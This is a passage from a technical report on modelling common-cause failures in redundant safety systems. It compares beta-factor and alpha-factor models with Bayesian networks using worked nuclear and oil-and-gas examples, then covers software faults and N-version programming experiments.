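If all five components failed independently, the system would fail with probability 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. The network gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the partial alpha-factor model gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. The alpha-factor model allows only components of the same type to share a cause, so it leaves out the team and the room that pumps 1 and 2 share with the generators. This omission probably explains much of the difference between the two models' results.

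If pump 1 fails and the cause is not yet known, the network's probability of system failure rises from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.038, a factor of 177. Most of that factor comes from losing the first train, which leaves the system dependent on the second. If the failures were independent, the second train would fail with probability 0.006. The shared causes raise this about sixfold, to 0.038.

That factor of six comes from reasoning back from the failed pump to its possible causes, then forward to generator 2, as with the two valves. The pump's failure makes it more likely that team X made a mistake or that something went wrong in room Y. Generator 2 shares that team and room, so it also becomes more likely to fail. Its failure would matter most because the second train has no other source of power. Pump 3 matters less because it shares only an installation procedure with pump 1, and pump 2 can take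 over from it.

Finding the cause changes the answer again:

| What the analyst knows | Probability of system failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing has failed yet | 0.00022 |
| Pump 1 has failed | 0.038 |
| … and there was a maintenance error | 0.053 |
| … and there was an environmental shock | 0.038 |
| … and there was an installation error | 0.014 |

An installation error is reassuring because it could not have affected generator 2. But the result stays above 0.006, probably because an installation error could be present without having broken the pump, so the analyst cannot rule out the other causes.

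Investigators are often unsure of the cause, but the network can also use uncertain judgements. Suppose that they have ruled out the environment and put the odds of an installation error at 70:30 and of a maintenance error at 30:70. When the analyst enters these odds as "virtual evidence", the probability of a maintenance error drops from 0.71 to 0.32, and the probability of system failure drops from 0.04 to 0.02.

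The example shows a calculation that cannot be done with a single β, because β contains no information about which team maintained generator 2. Its inputs are assumed, so the factor of six is not evidence about real cooling systems.

### From the Unified Partial Method to an influence diagram

An assessor also needs to know how much a particular defence, such as better separation, would change the network's probabilities. The UK nuclear industry had a scoring method for this, the Unified Partial Method, which Zitrou (2006) describes in *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures* as the industry's most widely used method at the time.

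AEA Technology developed the method from an earlier one by Rolls-Royce and Associates. It is a close relative of the Annex D checklist, and its weights likewise go back to Humphreys's work of 1987. The assessor rates a system against eight defences on a scale from A (weakest) to E. Each rating has a fixed score, and β is the sum of the scores divided by 50,000. Zitrou works through a group of three identical components with 2oo3 voting:

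| Defence | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | A | 1,750 |
| Separation | B | 580 |
| Environmental control | C | 100 |
| Operator interaction | D | 40 |
| Understanding | D | 25 |
| Analysis | D | 25 |
| Safety culture | D | 20 |
| Environmental testing | D | 15 |
| Total | | 2,555 |

The resulting β is 5.1%. The scores fall steeply from one level to the next, on the assumption that each further improvement is harder to achieve. Possible values of β run from about 0.1% to 30%, a much wider range than in Annex D.

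Zitrou's main objection is to the addition, because it gives each defence the same effect whatever the state of the others. In practice, clear written procedures should matter more when the staff understand the system poorly. Extra redundancy should help less if earlier analyses have confirmed that the design already copes well with shared failures. The method also produces a single number with no indication of how uncertain it is.

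Zitrou, Bedford and Walls propose an influence diagram as the replacement. This is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions, which here are the levels of the eight defences. Arrows lead from these decisions to six types of root cause, such as maintenance and design, and to three types of coupling factor: operational, hardware and environmental. Each root cause i has a rate rᵢ at which it causes failures, and each coupling factor j has a probability pᵢⱼ of turning such a failure into a common-cause event. If maintenance errors cause one failure every ten years and operational coupling spreads 5% of these failures, common-cause events occur at a rate of rᵢpᵢⱼ, or one every 200 years.

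This structure lets an assessor see whether a defence prevents failures or stops them from spreading. It can also represent how two defences strengthen or weaken each other's effect. The rates and probabilities are uncertain, so each has a distribution that the analyst can update with records from the international nuclear database, ICDE.

Experts supplied all the initial distributions. They drew the arrows in a workshop on emergency diesel generators and gave their estimates in a later exercise. The diagram is therefore a more careful record of engineering judgement than the scores, but it is still judgement until there are enough failures to correct it, which could take a long time because common-cause failures are rare.

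### A beta factor split by cause

In *Analysing Dependent Failures in a Bayesian Belief Network*, Konovessis, He and colleagues (2019) kept the beta factor but put it inside a Bayesian network and divided it into categories such as environment, maintenance and design. They applied this method to the plugging and abandonment of an oil or gas well. Because that field has no database of common-cause failures, they started from generic values and used a checklist to adjust them to the facility.

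In the Norwegian figures, the suggested β for shutdown valves is 12%. Using the checklist's weights, this could be split into 5.4% for design, 2.4% for the environment, and 4.2% for operation, maintenance and modifications. The network would then have three root nodes instead of one, each representing a shared cause that fails both valves.

The PFD of the pair is practically unchanged, because the three parts add up to the old β. The split is useful when the analyst changes one part, such as halving the environmental share after the valves are moved indoors. If the same team maintains the pressure transmitters, the analyst can also draw an arrow to them from the maintenance node alone. This would remove the earlier assumption that the sensors and valves fail independently. But the proportions are a judgement about typical plants, and a wrong split would give the wrong effect for each defence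 while the total still looked reasonable.

*Dynamic Bayesian Belief Network for long-term monitoring and system barrier failure analysis* (Fam, He and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, extended the network across several wells and over time. It adapted the General Dependency Model to use beta factors, partly because the Norwegian study had produced values for offshore equipment. Operators often hire one contractor to plug several wells that tap the same reservoir. If a crew centres the steel casing badly in one well, so that the cement fits poorly, it may well have done the same in the next. The network links the wells through the crew and shared conditions such as corrosive gas, so a leak in one raises the estimated probability of a leak in another.

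Time slices represent the slow deterioration of the cement and casing. Each slice depends only on the one before it, so the well's starting state has to include any relevant history. Fam and colleagues took the probabilities of deterioration from expert judgement. They had little alternative, since operators seldom inspect an abandoned well after the first period of monitoring.

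## When do the two approaches give different answers?

For a pair of identical valves, an analyst can choose β so that the beta-factor model and a Bayesian network give the same probability that both fail. The two models give different results when the analyst adds a third valve or learns why one valve failed, when the valves are not identical, or when a cause of failure also affects equipment outside the group.

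The two approaches give different answers mainly because a shared cause has a different effect in each. It fails every channel in the beta-factor model, whereas in a Bayesian network it can just raise each channel's probability of failure. The channels in the network are then independent given the causes the analyst has named.

| Question about redundancy | Beta-factor model | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
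| What does a shared cause do? | It fails every channel | It changes each channel's failure probability |
| How much can extra channels help? | By a factor of at most 1/β | Without limit, unless a named cause fails every channel |
| What about causes nobody has named? | β includes any that occur in the records behind it | They are missing unless the analyst adds a leak for the whole group |
| Can the channels be unequal? | Only if the analyst averages their failure rates | Yes, each has its own table |
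| Can a channel share different causes with different equipment? | No, it belongs to one group | Yes, each cause has its own arrows |
| What must the analyst supply? | A failure rate and one fraction | A probability for each cause, and for failure under it |

### Three valves and one maintenance team

Take a group of shutdown valves, any one of which can stop the flow. To leave test intervals out of the comparison, suppose that each valve has a fixed probability of failing on demand. One team maintains them all. Its work is poor 10% of the time, and poor maintenance raises each valve's failure probability from 0.0042 to 0.05. These invented numbers give an average failure probability of

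0.9 × 0.0042 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0088,

as in the earlier examples. Both valves of a pair fail with probability

0.9 × 0.0042² + 0.1 × 0.05² = 2.7 × 10⁻⁴,

more than three times the figure for independent valves. Periods of poor maintenance account for 94% of it.

An analyst who knew only these two results could fit a β to them. With p = 0.0088, the equation βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ gives a β of about 2.2%. Both models then describe the pair equally well, but they disagree about larger groups:

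| Number of valves | Beta-factor model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

For three valves the results differ by a factor of 15, which puts the beta-factor result in SIL 3 and the network's in SIL 4. Adding the third valve divides the probability of failure by 1.4 in the beta-factor model and by 21 in the network. The network's reduction is so large because even a badly maintained valve works 95% of the time. The PDS multiplier of 0.5 for three valves would lower the beta-factor result to 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, still nearly eight times the network's.

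The beta-factor model is sometimes less cautious than the Bayesian network. If the three channels vote 2oo3, so that any two failures defeat the group, the network gives 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and the beta-factor model gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. Poor maintenance often disables two of the three channels but not the third, and the beta-factor model leaves out such events.

The two approaches differ on how likely the third valve is to fail when two have already failed. In the Bayesian network, two failures make it 94% likely that maintenance was poor, and the third valve then has about a 5% probability of failing. In the beta-factor model, that probability is 73%. The difference matters to a maintenance manager who has found two failed valves and must decide whether to keep the plant running on the third.

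Failure records could settle the question if there were enough of them. Lilleheier considers data or expert knowledge on how many components fail together vital to choosing a model, but notes that such data are usually missing. Even if the network is right, a plant that tests ten of these three-valve groups once a year will find two or more valves failed together only about once in 130 years. In the international nuclear data, the whole group failed in 173 of the 440 events that disabled at least two components. This suggests that partial and complete group failures are both common among such events, although the count includes groups of two, where any double failure disables the whole group.

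### A cause that nobody listed

The network's figure for three valves depends on maintenance being the only shared cause. Suppose that there is another, such as contaminated hydraulic fluid, which stops every valve at once and which the analyst has left out. The true probabilities then depend on how often it occurs:

| Probability of the unlisted cause | Two valves fail | Three valves fail | Benefit of the third valve |
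|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 21 |
| 0.00001 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 |
| 0.00018 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 |

If the network omits a common cause that occurs on one demand in 100,000, the true probability that both valves in a pair fail is 4% higher than the network's result, a difference no plant could detect. The true probability that all three valves in a group fail is 80% higher. If the cause occurs on one demand in 10,000, the network's result for three valves is one-ninth of the true value, yet the cause accounts for only about one in 90 failures of a single valve. At 1.8 in 10,000, the true value for three valves equals the beta-factor model's result, and the network's apparent advantage disappears.

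A β based on failure counts does better here because the counts include failures from causes that nobody understood. With the unlisted cause at one in 10,000, an analyst who refitted β to the pair would get 3.3% and a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ for three valves. That probability is 2.6 times too high, but this error is less damaging to a safety case than a ninefold underestimate. The counts still exclude any cause that has not yet produced a failure.

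A network can account for unlisted shared causes with a leak attached to the whole group, like the one for the programmable controller in the previous section. The obvious source for the size of the leak is the same records used to estimate β. For three or more channels, the leak will often determine most of the result. IEC's reluctance to accept a PFD below 10⁻⁵ for any single safety system has a similar effect, because it stops an assessor from claiming to have listed every shared cause.

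### After one valve has failed

If technicians find that valve A has failed and know nothing else, both models give a 3.0% probability that valve B fails too. They give different answers once the technicians learn more. For example, the Bayesian network raises the probability to 5% if the maintenance records are poor and lowers it to 0.42% if they are good. The beta-factor model has no input for this finding because its β of 2.2% is an average over all causes. The analyst can only keep the 3.0% or treat the failure as independent, which gives 0.86%.

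An assessor can update the network before any failure occurs. If an audit finds poor maintenance, the network's estimate for three valves rises tenfold, from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. An assessor using a single β would have to guess how much to raise β.

### Unequal valves and overlapping groups

If the second valve is a different make that also fails on 0.88% of demands, but does so regardless of how good the maintenance is, the two valves no longer share a cause, and both fail with probability 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. Keeping the β of 2.2% would give a figure three and a half times as high. Averaging the valves' failure rates does not correct this, because the rates are the same and only the sensitivity to maintenance differs. An assessor could lower β to reflect the diversity, for which Annex D gives points, but the right reduction depends on how each valve responds to each cause.

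Models that need equal components are awkward to apply when components differ, as US nuclear practice shows. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the regulator's risk analysts, generally puts two types of diesel generator in separate groups if they differ enough to need separate failure data. The calculation then leaves out common-cause failures between the two types. The handbook calls this nonconservative, since the generators probably still share maintenance practices and surroundings.

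Diverse machines can also contain the same part. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of the auxiliary feedwater system. Designers use two kinds of drive so that one problem will not stop both pumps. The NRC still advises analysts to treat such shared parts as an uncertainty rather than model them explicitly, because there are too few events to estimate a probability.

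Overlapping groups cause the opposite error. Some of the regulator's plant models put the same generator in two groups to avoid missing a shared cause, so they count some common-cause failures twice.

### Causes that cross protection layers

Suppose that the team that maintains the pair of shutdown valves also maintains a relief valve, which protects the plant if both of them fail. The relief valve fails on 1% of demands after good maintenance and on 10% after poor maintenance, or 1.9% on average. An assessor who multiplies the layers' failure probabilities gets 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.019, or 5.1 × 10⁻⁶. The network gives

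0.9 × 0.0042² × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05² × 0.1 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is five times higher. The relief valve reduces the risk by a factor of 11, whereas its own average failure probability suggests 53.

The assessor may have used a good β for the two shutdown valves. But if both have failed, maintenance was almost certainly poor, so the relief valve is in much worse condition than usual when it is needed.

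The US regulator, the NRC, does not normally include common-cause failures between different systems in its plant models either, and it calls this omission nonconservative too. It says it leaves them out because analysts record failures by reactor unit and component, and because groups that crossed systems would become too large for the existing models. Some models do cover generators and water pumps that neighbouring reactors can share. The standard alpha factors seem too high for this shared equipment, because only about 10% of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 involved similar components at more than one unit. Until better estimates exist, the NRC's analysts multiply the alpha factors for such groups by 0.1.

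### An alpha factor for each cause

The partial alpha-factor model of O'Connor and Mosleh lies between the two approaches. It keeps the counting of failure events from the ordinary alpha-factor model but does the counting separately for each cause. It has two kinds of parameter:

- the partial alpha factor αₖ,ᵢ is the fraction of failure events from cause i in which exactly k components failed;
- the gamma factor γᵢ is the fraction of all failure events that came from cause i.

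For a particular group, the analyst adds up only the causes that its members share:

α′ₖ = Σ γᵢαₖ,ᵢ.

The result goes into the same formulas as an ordinary alpha factor. If the components share every cause, the sum equals the ordinary alpha factor.

In O'Connor and Mosleh's cooling system, pumps 1 and 2 have the same maintenance team and location. Maintenance causes 35% of pump failures, with a partial alpha factor of 0.03, and the environment causes 50%, with a factor of 0.057. The pair's α′₂ is therefore 0.35 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.057, or 0.039. Pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. Installation causes 15% of failures, with a factor of 0.007, so their α′₂ is 0.15 × 0.007, or 0.001. An ordinary alpha-factor model would assign 0.04 to either pair, which is nearly 40 times too high for pumps 1 and 3. Pump 1 can belong to both groups without double counting because each cause appears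 in only one of them.

After a failure with a known cause, the analyst sets that cause's γ to 1 and the others to zero. This answers the question a single β could not, and it does not require a Bayesian network. But the components in a group must still be of the same type and equally reliable, and O'Connor and Mosleh concede that most problems of the ordinary model remain.

### Idaho National Laboratory's comparison

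Idaho National Laboratory maintains the common-cause failure database for the US nuclear regulator, which has a computer model of every operating reactor. Analysts use these models to assess events. The nuclear industry had objected that the alpha factors in such assessments average over all causes, including ones unrelated to the failure being assessed.

The laboratory compared two replacements, the partial alpha-factor model and O'Connor and Mosleh's Bayesian network, which is called the General Dependency Model. The regulator did not release the original report, but Ma and colleagues published a revision in 2021. They judged the models by what data was available, what software each would need and how easy it would be to assess an event, but did not test which one predicts failures better.

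They preferred the partial alpha-factor model, while granting that the network's structure "lends itself directly to event assessment" and copes with unequal components. Their reasons were practical:

- **Data.** Some of the network's parameters do not appear in failure records at all, so prior assumptions could drive the result. Partial alpha factors need only counts, though the counts are small.
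- **Software.** The regulator's program has no solver for Bayesian networks, and Ma and colleagues thought that writing one would be prohibitively expensive. Partial alpha factors need only extra input fields and a changed calculation.
- **Ease of use.** A network of every relationship in a reactor would be unwieldy. With partial alpha factors, the fault trees (the diagrams that combine component failures into system failures) keep their structure, and an analyst only has to select the cause.

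These reasons matter less for a single SIS. A process plant has no national set of reactor models to convert, and a network for three transmitters and two valves is small enough for ordinary commercial software. However, data are likely to be scarcer for a process plant than in the nuclear industry.

Even the preferred model strained the nuclear data. The laboratory's database held 434 common-cause events, classified by 16 causes and 11 coupling factors. O'Connor and Mosleh's estimates assume that each cause spreads through one coupling factor, but the 67 events caused by design errors alone had spread through nine. Ma and colleagues therefore merged the causes into five groups and gave each group a single coupling factor. They tried the method on emergency diesel generators that failed to start, treating the records as if they all came from pairs:

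| Cause group | All failure events | Common-cause events | Partial alpha factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Design | 24 | 1 | 4.2% |
| Environment | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Other | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 184 | 4 | 2.2% |

Taken literally, these results mean that design failures are twice as likely as the average failure to be shared, based on one event, and that environmental failures are never shared. The second result cannot be right, because among components of all types that failed while running, 8 of 59 environmental failures (14%) were common-cause events. Any real estimate would have to start from a prior, and Ma and colleagues criticized the network for needing one.

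They also dropped a feature that they had listed as a strength, the ability to assign a component to several groups. The regulator's models would not include it because it added complexity and required more data collection. The reduced version could distinguish causes within a group but could not represent the overlapping groups in O'Connor and Mosleh's example.

Another example, with invented data, suggests that knowing the cause may matter less than expected. One of three identical trains has failed, and the analyst wants the probability that a shared cause defeats all three. The ordinary alpha-factor model gives 0.95%. When the cause is known, the probability is 0.75% for a faulty installation procedure, 1.06% for the environment and 1.12% for the maintenance staff. If the analyst instead judges that the failure could not have been shared, the probability drops to 0.0014%. That yes-or-no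 judgement changes the result by a factor of several hundred, far more than the choice between causes, and both versions of the alpha-factor model still require it.

### The case for a causal network

The argument for a network had come from the same two institutions. Five people wrote the 2010 proposal (Kelly and colleagues), one from the laboratory and four from the regulator. In an event assessment, analysts give even the equipment that worked some chance of failing, because they want to find out how close the plant came to an accident.

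Kelly and colleagues also objected to using alpha factors that average over all causes for this purpose. The result could be too high, or it could be too low because a bad procedure can affect equipment outside a group of identical pumps, while the models only cover failures within the group. They also complained that risk assessments had long shown that common-cause failure was important without showing engineers where to direct their efforts.

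In one paper's Bayesian network of two generators, the probability that the second generator fails once the first has failed depends on the cause. It is 0.62% if the cause was the state of another component and 0.95% if it was a design error. In the paper's comparison, the alpha-factor approach gives only two possible values, 3% if the failure might be shared and 0.49% if it was independent. The paper concludes that a network can provide more precise estimates.

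The 3% is the network's own result when all nine causes are present at once, whereas an alpha factor is an average over actual failures. This difference weakens the comparison. With the cause unknown, the network gives only about 0.5%. The example shows how to condition on a cause, but all its inputs are illustrative, so it cannot show that the resulting answers are better.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that their list of causes concentrated on components and would need more of the human failings that inspectors find. They also noted that estimating how often each cause is present might require plants' own records of problems and repairs, and that analysts would have to connect the network to the existing fault trees.

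### Which objections still stand

Two of Idaho's objections to the network, including its complexity, have since weakened somewhat. *Multi-hazard probabilistic safety assessments using Bayesian networks* (Mohan, van Gelder and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that includes both equipment and operators at a nuclear plant facing floods and earthquakes. Splitting the network into linked subnetworks halved its memory use and cut its running time by more than three quarters.

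Dividing the network to make this saving can lose the dependence between failures that the network is meant to model, because each link passes on only the overall probability of a variable. If the two valves in the maintenance example were in separate subnetworks, each would pass on its 0.0088, and the calculation would give a probability of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ that both fail, instead of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Mohan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping dependent parts in the same subnetwork or checking the divided model against the full one. Their example covers a single accident scenario, far less than a complete reactor model.

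On software, an analyst no longer has to choose between a network and fault trees. In *Modelling complexity in system safety*, Tolo and Andrews (2025) keep the fault tree but replace the separate probabilities of dependent events with joint ones. For the two valves, the joint probabilities would be 0.00027 that both fail, 0.0085 that only the first fails, 0.0085 that only the second fails, and 0.983 that neither fails. The method also works for dependencies between whole subsystems, so it could represent the team that maintains both the shutdown valves and the relief valve. Tolo and Andrews have mostly obtained the joint probabilities from other kinds of model, but a small Bayesian network could supply them just as well. Neither advance provides any data, so Idaho's first objection still applies.

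Partial alpha factors were meant to address Kelly and colleagues' complaint about averages. The laboratory and the regulator continued to develop them as "causal alpha factors", and *Research Activities Associated with the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Hunter, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed their suitability and the gaps in the data. The estimates do differ between causes. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an alpha factor for a pair of 1.1% overall but 3.5% for environmental causes.

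The records behind such figures are poor. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) point out that the database allows only one cause per failure. They repeat an example in which a pump fails from humidity after technicians seal its control cabinet improperly and a steam pipe then leaks. The database would record only humidity, although the failure required both the maintenance error and the leak. A network with a full probability table could represent that combination, but the noisy-OR shortcut that Kelly and colleagues used could not.

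The coding is also inconsistent. For one event, the database lists an installation error as the cause of the shared failure but an inadequate procedure as the cause of both individual failures. Failures of unknown cause seem unusually unlikely to be shared, with two common-cause events against about 438 individual failures, but this may only be because investigators look harder for a cause when several components fail together. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, which means roughly that the upper limit is more than 20 times the median. Wishart and colleagues would discard these estimates.

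Wishart and colleagues also want to remove failures from extreme environmental stress, such as debris that blocks the water intakes. The alpha factor for these failures is about 0.22, ten times the average. They argue that such failures are consequences of a particular event and that analysts should model them that way. That means naming the cause and connecting it to everything it affects, which is close to what Kelly and colleagues proposed.

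In July 2026, Ma and colleagues recommended against using causal alpha factors in event assessments for now. They prefer ordinary alpha factors with separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment. The causal estimates mix dissimilar components, and their cause categories often do not match the deficiencies that inspectors find. The laboratory plans no further research on them. The shortage of data that counted against the Bayesian network in 2021 has therefore also ruled out, for now, the simpler model that Idaho preferred to it. Kelly and colleagues' objection to averages has still not been addressed in practice.

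Better records may still not provide enough data on each group of causes. US reactors had about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001, but about three a year between 2017 and 2020. With five groups of causes, three events a year is an average of less than one per group for the whole country.

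## What happens when the shared cause is a software or design fault?

A software fault that defeats one channel usually defeats every other channel that runs the same program. Analysts therefore often set β to 1 for identical software, which gives no credit for the extra copies. The main alternative to identical copies is design diversity, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job. Diverse programs fail together less often than copies do, but much more often than they would if their failures were independent.

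### Identical copies

Software fails when it receives a trigger, which is an input that a fault in the code causes it to mishandle. Suppose the program in a pressure-protection function ignores a reading that jumps too far between two scans, because the programmer took such jumps for electrical noise. A sudden pressure surge would then defeat every channel, since each runs the same code and measures the same pipe. In *Probabilistic modelling of common cause failures in digital I&C systems*, a review of nuclear practice, Tyrväinen (2021) finds a consensus that a β of 1 is suitable for identical redundant software.

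Nuclear analysts often assume a software failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ without detailed analysis. Two independent programs would then fail together with probability 10⁻⁸, but two copies of the same program, with a β of 1, would do so with probability 10⁻⁴. In the 61508 Association's pressure-protection example, the logic solver contributed 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ to the PFD. Adding a software term of 10⁻⁴, about 50 times larger, would raise the total only from 0.00129 to 0.00139, because the valves account for most of it.

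A β of 1 can be too pessimistic if the copies receive slightly different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes fault-tolerant Tandem computers that ran two copies of their software loosely in step. The second copy kept the system going in 82% of software failures, because many faults appear only in a particular internal state that the two machines did not share. In a separate experiment, researchers repeated failed calculations with slightly altered inputs, and the repeats failed between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Three transmitters with slightly different readings might therefore protect against a fault that occurs at one exact pressure, but not against one that occurs in every fast surge.

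### Why IEC 61508 regulates development instead

IEC 61508 leaves software out of the β calculation and relies instead on its requirements for software development, because software has no wear-out rate to put into the PFD formula. Software's failure probability depends on which inputs it mishandles and how often the plant produces them.

Failure caused by a software fault still has a probability. Littlewood and colleagues point out that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, while the triggering input arrives as randomly as a hardware breakdown. It is hard to get enough evidence to estimate this probability. To show with 99% confidence that a program's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 10⁻³, testers need about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.01. For 10⁻⁴ they need about 46,000, and a cautious assessor restarts the count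 after every correction to the code.

Engineers completed a test of this kind for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, so it is feasible for some safety functions. It is much less feasible for aircraft controls that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at this level of reliability, experiments also cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently. An auditor can check whether a developer followed the required process, but this does not give a probability that two channels fail together.

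### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system compares or votes on the outputs. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and checked the outputs against a program they trusted.

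Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 that their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Knight and Leveson's counts also give the average probability that every version in a randomly chosen group fails:

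| Versions in the group | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The second version gives a redundancy credit of 54, compared with about 1,900 if the versions failed independently. In the PDS method's terms, β is 1.8%, which is within Annex D's range for logic hardware. The third version reduces the probability of failure by another factor of 12, because it fails in only 8.5% of the cases where two particular versions have failed. The PDS developers assume 50% for hardware. The shared mistakes therefore resemble non-lethal shocks more than lethal ones. These figures are averages, though, and a single bad program accounts for half of all the failures.

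About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, several students checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. One program failed 37 times because of this mistake, and each time another program with the same mistake failed on the same case. Programs from different universities still shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several shared faults.

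The experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than independence predicts, not that the method is useless. Some of its proponents attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, several versions were more reliable on average than one. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average 2oo3 group was about ten times better than the average single program, but some groups were worse than some single programs.

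N-version programming was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because of its cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to start experimenting with the technique again.

### The difficulty function

Programs written by teams that had no contact can still fail together, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, express this with what is now called the difficulty function, θ(x), which is the probability that an independently developed version fails on input x. "Independently developed" means here that each version is a random draw from all the programs that such teams might write, and that one draw does not influence another.

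For a fixed input x, two versions both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). In operation the input X is random, so the joint probability is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Since the variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]²,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so independent development does not guarantee independent failures.

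The size of the variance matters a great deal. In each row below, a single version fails on one input in 1,000:

| How difficulty varies | Var(θ) | Two versions fail | Three versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.001 on every input | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| θ = 1 on 0.1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

The last row is equivalent to a β of 1, even though different people wrote the programs. Fleming's beta-factor model mixes the first and last rows, so a few inputs make every version fail and failures on the remaining inputs are independent. In Knight and Leveson's data, E[θ]² is about 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the average pair fails with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the variance of θ accounts for about 96% of the joint failures.

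Eckhardt and Lee had no such data, so they assumed a distribution. In their main example, even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail, and the average version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. Five versions with majority voting then reduce the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, whereas they would reduce it by more than five orders of magnitude if versions failed independently. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ takes 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

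Unlike 1ooN voting, majority voting can also be less reliable than a single version when most versions fail on the same input. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority vote among three versions chosen at random fails 65% of the time, and larger groups fail more often.

The formula gives the average over all pairs of programs that teams might write, not the reliability of one pair. Two specific programs may have no failing inputs in common, or all of them. Estimating θ directly would take many versions of the same program, and a real project has only two or three. An assessor therefore cannot multiply two PFDs of 10⁻³ to claim 10⁻⁶, and cannot get the correct number from the model either.

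### Different methods, different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team develops software in the same way, so all versions have the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If one team uses method A and the other method B, perhaps with different programming languages or test methods, the result becomes

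P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair would then be more reliable than one whose members fail independently.

If each method in the middle row of the table has its own 1% of hard inputs, the probability that both versions fail depends on how much the two sets overlap. If the sets are identical, the probability is 10⁻⁴. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, it is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a considerable difference in method has only halved it. The overlap would have to fall to 1% of A's hard inputs to match independence, and below 1% to do better.

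There is little evidence that real methods differ so much. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in a separate experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment "rather a contrived one". Different methods should still help a 1oo2 pair on average if both methods are equally good. A second method that produces much worse programs can cancel the benefit, and with 2oo3 voting a mixture of methods can be worse than a single method.

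Using different methods also does not help if the specification is wrong. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier experiment had already debugged, so their β of 1.8% excludes most failures caused by specification errors. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry body, recommends a β near 1 for channels within one system even when their software is diverse. Tyrväinen explains that EPRI considers the functional specification, which the channels share, the most likely source of failures.

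Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worthwhile. Airbus used it for the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

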